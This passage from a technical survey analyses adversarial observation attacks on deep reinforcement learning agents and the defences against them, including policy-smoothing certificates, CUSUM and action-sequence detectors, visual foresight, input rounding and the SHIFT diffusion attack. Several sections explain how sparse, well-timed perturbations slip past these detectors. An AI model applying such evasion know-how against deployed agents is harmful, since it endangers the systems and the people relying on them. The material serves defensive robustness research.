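Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah with a SAC agent. Agents trained at one fixed perturbation size did well at that size but poorly at much smaller or larger ones. Training with α = 0.6 gave good returns over the whole range, including without an attack, though specialised agents were slightly better at some sizes.

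The experiments used one task and three training runs per setting, and they didn't include timed attacks. A timed attacker would be a particularly hard test because it would strike in the states where this training uses the smallest perturbations. If no policy could survive a larger perturbation in those states, training on one wouldn't help. But if the estimate of the safe size is too cautious, the agent could be unprepared for attacks it could have learned to survive. RICE also focuses on critical states, but it restarts training from them without perturbing any observations.

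### Certifying the return of a whole episode

None of these training methods guarantees a minimum return over an episode. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* does so by adding fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every new observation. The guarantee limits the total size of the perturbations over the episode instead of the number of perturbed steps:

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_L‖²) ≤ B

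In the rest of this section, B stands for this total. Changing 100 observations by 0.1 each gives a total of 1, and so does changing one observation by 1. The attacker can divide the total in any way and choose each perturbation after seeing what the agent has done so far.

Suppose the agent with added noise achieves some outcome, such as winning a point, with probability at least p when nobody attacks. Under any attack within the limit, it still achieves that outcome with probability at least

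Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645. If B = σ, subtracting 1 leaves 0.645, and Φ(0.645) is about 0.74. The agent that won 95% of points still wins at least 74%.

The agent's actions reveal something about the noise it has received, so the proof has to account for an attacker who uses this information to choose later perturbations. The paper shows that, for the purpose of the bound, the worst such attacker is no worse than one who uses all of B on the first observation. The bound is exact in a game where the first observation decides the outcome. The guarantee therefore holds against a perfectly timed attack, even one that perturbs a single step.

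The bound also shows how much a limit on the number of perturbed steps helps the defender. If each perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.5σ, perturbing k steps uses a total of 0.5σ√k. For p = 0.95, the guarantee becomes:

| Perturbed steps | Total B | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5σ | 0.87 |
| 4 | σ | 0.74 |
| 16 | 2σ | 0.36 |
| 100 | 5σ | 0.0004 |

Against an attacker who perturbs all 100 steps, the guarantee is practically worthless, but against one or four perturbed steps it is useful.

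The experiments used Cartpole, Freeway, Mountain Car, and a version of Pong that ends after one point. They also tested a timed attack that perturbed a DQN agent's observation only if this could make the agent choose an action whose Q-value was far enough below the best one. In Pong and Cartpole, the guaranteed return of agents with noise was higher than the return of unprotected agents under this attack.

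The attack did little damage to the agents that add noise, much less than the bound allows. This could mean the bound is too pessimistic or the attack was weak. An attacker can estimate the agent's average response to noise but doesn't know which noise the agent will draw next.

For a full game of Pong, the guarantee was too weak to be useful. The bound allows for a perturbation that ruins all future rewards, whereas a miss in Pong usually loses one point. Causing 21 misses takes a total perturbation about 4.6 times as large as causing one, because the total grows with the square root of the number of equal perturbations. Keeping B/σ the same would therefore take about 4.6 times as much noise, more than the agent can tolerate.

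The certificate also guarantees little against many of the L∞ attacks on Atari agents. Changing all 7,056 pixels of one image by 0.01 gives an L2 norm of 0.84, and changing two images this way gives a total of 1.19. To keep B = σ, the noise would need a standard deviation of 1.19 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, which would obscure the image. With changes of 0.001, a standard deviation of 0.12 would be enough.

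The guarantee also does not cover the original agent without noise, tampering with the agent's memory or actions, or a changed environment. The bound on the average return comes from 10,000 sample episodes and holds with 95% confidence, so it applies only to conditions like those in the sample.

Other certificates check each action separately. If no perturbation within ε can change any action, the return stays the same. However, a single uncertified step can make the guarantee for the whole episode useless. *CROP* (2021) certifies individual actions and also gives lower bounds on the total reward, either by adding noise to the whole trajectory or by treating each state separately.

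*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) obtains tighter bounds than the original policy smoothing method as the total perturbation grows, especially in Freeway. It also certifies agents against attacks limited by the plain sum of perturbation sizes (an L1 norm). Under that limit, 100 changes of 0.1 total 10 instead of 1, so an attacker can no longer lower the total by spreading a perturbation over many steps.

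## Detecting and cleaning rare perturbations at run time

Besides using robust training and certificates before an attack, a defender can check observations while the agent is acting and discard or repair suspicious ones. Lin, Hong and colleagues claim that rare perturbations are harder to detect, but this is still largely untested because researchers testing detectors have mostly perturbed every step or a large share of them.

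### How much a few strikes hide

Some detectors check each observation separately, so their chance of catching a given perturbed image doesn't depend on how many images the attacker alters. Altering fewer images helps the attacker only by giving the detector fewer chances to catch one. A detector that catches each perturbed image independently with probability 0.5 catches at least one of three 87.5% of the time.

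False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose an attacker perturbs 3 of 1,000 steps, and a detector flags all three but also flags 1% of clean steps. The 997 clean steps produce about 10 false alarms, so only about 23% of the alarms are correct. If the attacker had perturbed half of the steps, 99% of the alarms would be correct. Counting alarms over the whole episode doesn't help much, because the attack adds only about 3 alarms, and the number in a clean episode typically varies by about that much around its average of 10.

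The 23% figure overstates how often alarms are correct, because it covers only episodes that contain an attack. If one episode in 100 contains an attack, 100 episodes produce 3 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only 0.3% of alarms are correct.

Other detectors add up evidence over many steps, so a single odd observation is less likely to cause a false alarm. One standard method, CUSUM, keeps a running total. At each step it adds a suspicion score minus a fixed allowance, resets the total to zero if it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit. With an allowance of 1.5 and a limit of 4, steps that score 3 trigger an alarm only at the third in a row. If a clean step scoring 0 follows each attacked step, the total keeps returning to zero and never reaches the limit. In TORCS, where one steering error can crash the car, an alarm at the third suspicious step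 would come too late.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, tested CUSUM and a detector that raises an alarm after three unusually large changes in a row between neighbouring images. An isolated perturbed image can't trigger this alarm by itself, however visible it is, because it causes at most two such changes, one when it appears and one when the normal image returns. Two perturbed images in a row can cause the three changes needed to trigger it.

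Perturbing fewer steps can make an attack easier to notice for detectors that compare neighbouring images. Darkening every image by the same amount hardly changes the differences between neighbours, but darkening a single image creates two sudden jumps. In Freeway, both detectors caught a standard gradient-based attack that changed pixels by up to 15/255 and missed the same attack at 1/255. The size of the perturbation made the difference, since the attacker perturbed every step in both cases, and the tests didn't include sparse attacks.

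### Looking for unusual sequences of actions

AD³, the detector in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, uses the agent's actions instead of its images. It estimates from clean games how often each action follows another. During play, it makes the same estimate for the current game and measures how far it differs from the clean one. In Pong, the threshold is the largest difference in 24 other clean games. The detector skips the first 400 steps, when the estimate is still unstable, and then judges the difference over a window of 200 steps.

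With perturbations of size 0.01 throughout each game, AD³ detected all five attacks on all three Pong agents without false alarms. In Freeway, it had perfect results in 12 of 15 combinations of attack and agent. Some Freeway attacks were harder to detect because they changed only 20% to 30% of actions. AD³ also did worse in Breakout, because attacked games often ended before it had recorded enough actions.

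A timed attack changes far fewer actions. Three wrong actions in 1,000 steps directly affect at most six of the 999 pairs of consecutive actions, although the victim's later behaviour may also change. The paper acknowledges that an attacker could strike less often to avoid detection, which would reduce the damage, but it doesn't test intermittent attacks.

The delay matters more in some tasks than others. A point in Pong takes about 105 steps, so an agent could lose nearly four points in the first 400 steps and still win the game. A 400-step drive in TORCS would end before a detector with these settings had checked anything.

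### Predicting the current image

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, proposed a defence that can respond at the perturbed step itself:

1. A network predicts the current image from the previous images and actions.
2. The policy computes its action probabilities for both the predicted and the observed image.
3. If the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities add up to more than a threshold, the agent acts on the predicted image.

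This comparison works well for detecting attacks timed by the action-preference score. Suppose the victim gives its favourite action a probability of 0.90 and its least preferred action 0.02, for a score of 0.88. To make the least preferred action overtake the favourite, a perturbation must shift those two probabilities by at least 0.88 in total. If the prediction is accurate, the detector measures a difference at least that large. Successful attacks are therefore easiest to detect at the confident moments this attacker waits for.

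The experiments used DQN agents in five Atari games, with perturbations of up to 0.003. In the main detection test, the attacker perturbed each step with probability 0.5, and visual foresight generally did better than three detectors designed for single images. The precision measured in that test wouldn't apply to a rare attack, because about half of the steps were perturbed. A separate test varied the attack rate from 0% to 100%. Agents that acted on the predictions kept good returns even when the attacker perturbed a large share of steps, while agents that took a random action after each alarm did not. The lower attack rates in this test are closer to a rare attack, but the attacker chose the steps at random.

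The prediction also depends on recent images, which the attacker may have altered. Lin, Liu and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the perturbations are meant to fool the policy and not the prediction network. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* casts doubt on that. It tested visual foresight in Pong against perturbations of size 0.01 at every step:

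| Attack | Return without defence | Return with visual foresight |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, computed afresh at each step | −21.0 | 21.0 |
| UAP-S, same perturbation for every state | −21.0 | 0.7 |
| UAP-O, same perturbation for every image | −19.8 | 0.4 |
| OSFW, one perturbation per game | −20.0 | −19.7 |
| OSFW(U), one perturbation for all games | −21.0 | −21.0 |

One likely reason for the failures is that a repeated perturbation appears in all the earlier images the network uses, so the prediction may reproduce the perturbation's effect. An isolated strike leaves those images clean. The network in this test used three earlier images, and a random attack on half of the steps would leave all three clean only one time in eight. Visual foresight should therefore work best against isolated strikes, but neither paper tested it against a timed attack.

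An attacker who knows about the defence could start perturbing earlier to corrupt the prediction too. Lin, Liu and colleagues note that this requires perturbing more steps and makes the attack easier to notice. If the prediction uses three earlier images, a one-step attack could grow to four steps.

A more serious limitation is that a genuine surprise can look like an attack. If a pedestrian suddenly steps into the road, the observed image shows the pedestrian, but the predicted image may show an empty road. An agent that trusts the prediction would keep driving instead of braking. This is less of a problem in Atari games, where the next image is usually predictable.

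Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, use two networks to protect simulated robots. The first learns to reproduce clean sequences of observations, and a large error signals an attack. The second estimates the true observation from the sequence so far. The policy doesn't change, so the agent behaves as usual when there is no alarm. They report results comparable to adversarial training in MuJoCo. Their formal model lets the attacker choose when to strike, but they create the second network's attack examples by perturbing every observation in a set of clean recordings. A single perturbed observation after a clean history may look quite different from these examples.

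### Rounding the input

A defender can also clean every observation without first deciding whether it is suspicious. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) rounds each input to the nearest of a few learned values and trains the agent on the rounded inputs. A perturbation has no effect unless it changes the value to which an input is rounded.

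For example, if the learned values are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, the boundaries are at 0.25 and 0.6. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can't change how an input of 0.45 is rounded. But an attacker can change an input of 0.58 to 0.68, which is rounded to 0.8 instead of 0.4, so rounding turns a change of 0.1 into one of 0.4. A timed attacker could wait for a decisive state in which important inputs are close to a boundary.

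When each pixel was rounded to one of four learned values, a Freeway agent scored 32.9 under attack at ε = 3/255 and 28.1 at 5/255, while an ordinary agent scored 0 at both sizes. Evenly spaced values gave 32.7 and 27.8, so learning the values added little in Freeway. In Pong, the agent with learned values still scored −20.3 at 10/255. In five MuJoCo tasks, rounding raised a robustness score by between 1.3 and 22.8 points out of 100. That score was averaged over three attacks and a range of perturbation sizes. Rounding added about 5% to training time.

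The attacker perturbed every step in all of these tests. The stronger attacks also used gradients to search for perturbations. Rounding disrupts gradients, so an attack designed around the rounding boundaries might do more damage.

*On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a sufficiently smooth policy loses at most a constant times the largest difference between a clean and a perturbed input after cleaning, where the loss is measured in return. That maximum covers all states, so a single state near a rounding boundary can make the guarantee weak even if rounding works well almost everywhere else.

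### Reconstructing the true state

In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024), the agent keeps a set of states it could be in, called its belief. Suppose an agent in a corridor observes position 5, and an attacker can shift each observation by up to 1. The agent could be at 4, 5 or 6. After it moves one place to the right, it could be at 5, 6 or 7. If it now observes 8, which implies 7, 8 or 9, it must be at 7. The agent then chooses the action with the best worst-case result over the states in its belief.

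This method assumes that any observation may be perturbed, so it doesn't take full advantage of the attack's sparsity. If the agent knew that at most one of three observations was false and its moves were reliable, it could trust the position that two of them agreed on.

In a continuous grid world, the belief-based agent earned 176 under an attack with ε = 0.5, compared with −53 for an ordinary DQN agent. For images, Sun and Zheng replace the belief calculation with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise added to clean images. The model produces several cleaned versions of each observation, and the agent again prepares for the worst one. With ε = 15/255 and the strongest attack, this agent scored 19.3 in Pong and 28.8 in Freeway, while an ordinary agent scored −21 and 0. An agent that used the diffusion model without preparing for the worst version scored 18.8 in Pong, so cleaning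 accounted for nearly all of the benefit in that game.

These tests also used only attacks at every step. Cleaning every image lowers an agent's score even when nobody attacks. In Freeway, the score without an attack fell from 34 to 28.8, or to 31.2 with a faster diffusion model, which is a large loss if attacks are rare.

### Replacing the content of the image

Diffusion models can remove noise, but attackers can also use them to create plausible false images. The SHIFT attack of Sun, Liu and colleagues generates an image that fits the game so far, then adjusts it to make the victim choose an action with a low Q-value. It can remove a pedestrian from a road or move the ball in Pong. A second network helps keep the image realistic.

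SHIFT uses the value gap to choose which steps to perturb. At an attack rate of 25%, it perturbs a step if the current gap is among the top 25% so far and it has perturbed fewer than 25% of the steps up to that point. The attacker doesn't have to set a threshold in advance, but it can't use much of its budget in an early burst. Unused perturbations remain available for later in the episode.

There are two versions. SHIFT-O shows the victim the true image between strikes, while SHIFT-I continues a false story. For SHIFT-I, the stated attack rate therefore counts only the steps at which the attack tries to cause a wrong action, although the victim also receives generated images at the others. The following returns are for an agent protected by DMBP, which uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the true state from recent observations:

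| Environment | No attack | SHIFT-O, 15% | SHIFT-O, 25% | SHIFT-O, 100% | SHIFT-I, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | −14.0 | −20.4 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 31.6 | 31.0 | 22.0 | 13.8 |
| Doom | 75.4 | 71.4 | 65.4 | −184.8 | −101.6 |
| AirSim driving | 40.3 | 28.1 | 22.8 | 20.8 | 11.7 |

In Pong and AirSim, SHIFT-O did more than 60% of its full damage by perturbing 15% of steps. In Freeway it did about 20%, and in Doom less than 2%. SHIFT-I did far more damage at 15%, but only because it also falsified the images between those steps. In Pong, SHIFT-O lowered the return to −9.2 against Sun and Zheng's diffusion defence at an attack rate of 25%.

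These are the only results covered here on cleaning methods against a timed attack schedule, and 15% still means hundreds of attacks in a long game. The experiments also do not compare this schedule with random timing.

SHIFT was hard to detect even when it perturbed every step. CUSUM and the detector based on consecutive changes missed it in Freeway. A detector for diffusion-generated images flagged 98% of ordinary generated images in Pong but only 3.2% of SHIFT-O's. At that rate, it would flag at least one of three perturbed images only 9% of the time, assuming its results for different images are independent. However, a detector that uses the history might notice a sparse SHIFT-O attack more easily than a constant one, because a pedestrian who vanishes for a single image and then returns is an obvious inconsistency. Sun, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that sudden disappearances could reveal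 the attack, but they tested the detectors only with perturbations at every step.

### Checking harder in decisive states

AD³, visual foresight and the detector of Xiong, Eappen and colleagues each use one threshold for all states. A defender who expects timed attacks could focus on checking decisive states, which can be identified with the same state-ranking methods that help explain an agent. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 steps are decisive and all three strikes occur there. A detector that checks only those 50 steps, with the same 1% false-alarm rate, raises about 0.5 false alarms instead of 10. About 86% of its alarms in an attacked episode are then correct, instead of 23%. The defender could also use slower, more thorough checks, since they would run at only 5% of steps.

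The defender sees the same perturbed image as the agent, so the attacker could make a decisive state look unimportant. The defender should therefore judge importance from earlier images or a predicted one, which an isolated attack doesn't perturb. Checking only the steps that seem important can also miss set-up errors. In the decision tree of Yu and colleagues, the best attack starts at a step where both actions have the same value, so a defender who relied on the value gap wouldn't check that step.

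After an alarm, the agent could hand over to a fallback controller, such as a simple program that slows the car using a different sensor. Handing over is worthwhile if

p · D > (1 − p) · C,

where p is the probability that the alarm is correct, D is the damage the handover prevents and C is the cost of a needless handover. If 23% of alarms are correct, D must be more than 3.3 times C. If only one episode in 100 contains an attack, it must be about 330 times C. Checking only the 50 decisive steps lowers that to about 17 times.

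A fallback policy that relies on the same images may make the same mistake, since perturbations sometimes transfer between policies. The fallback also has to take over before the wrong action causes damage, so the detector can't wait for hundreds of steps of evidence.

The closest experiment to a handover is in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, where an AD³ alarm suspends the game. An undefended Pong agent lost all ten games under each of five attacks that perturbed every step, while the agent with AD³ lost none. But suspended games counted as not lost, and many tasks can't be suspended in this way. A car on a motorway, for example, can't simply stop where it is. An attacker could also trigger false alarms to stop an agent that would otherwise have succeeded.
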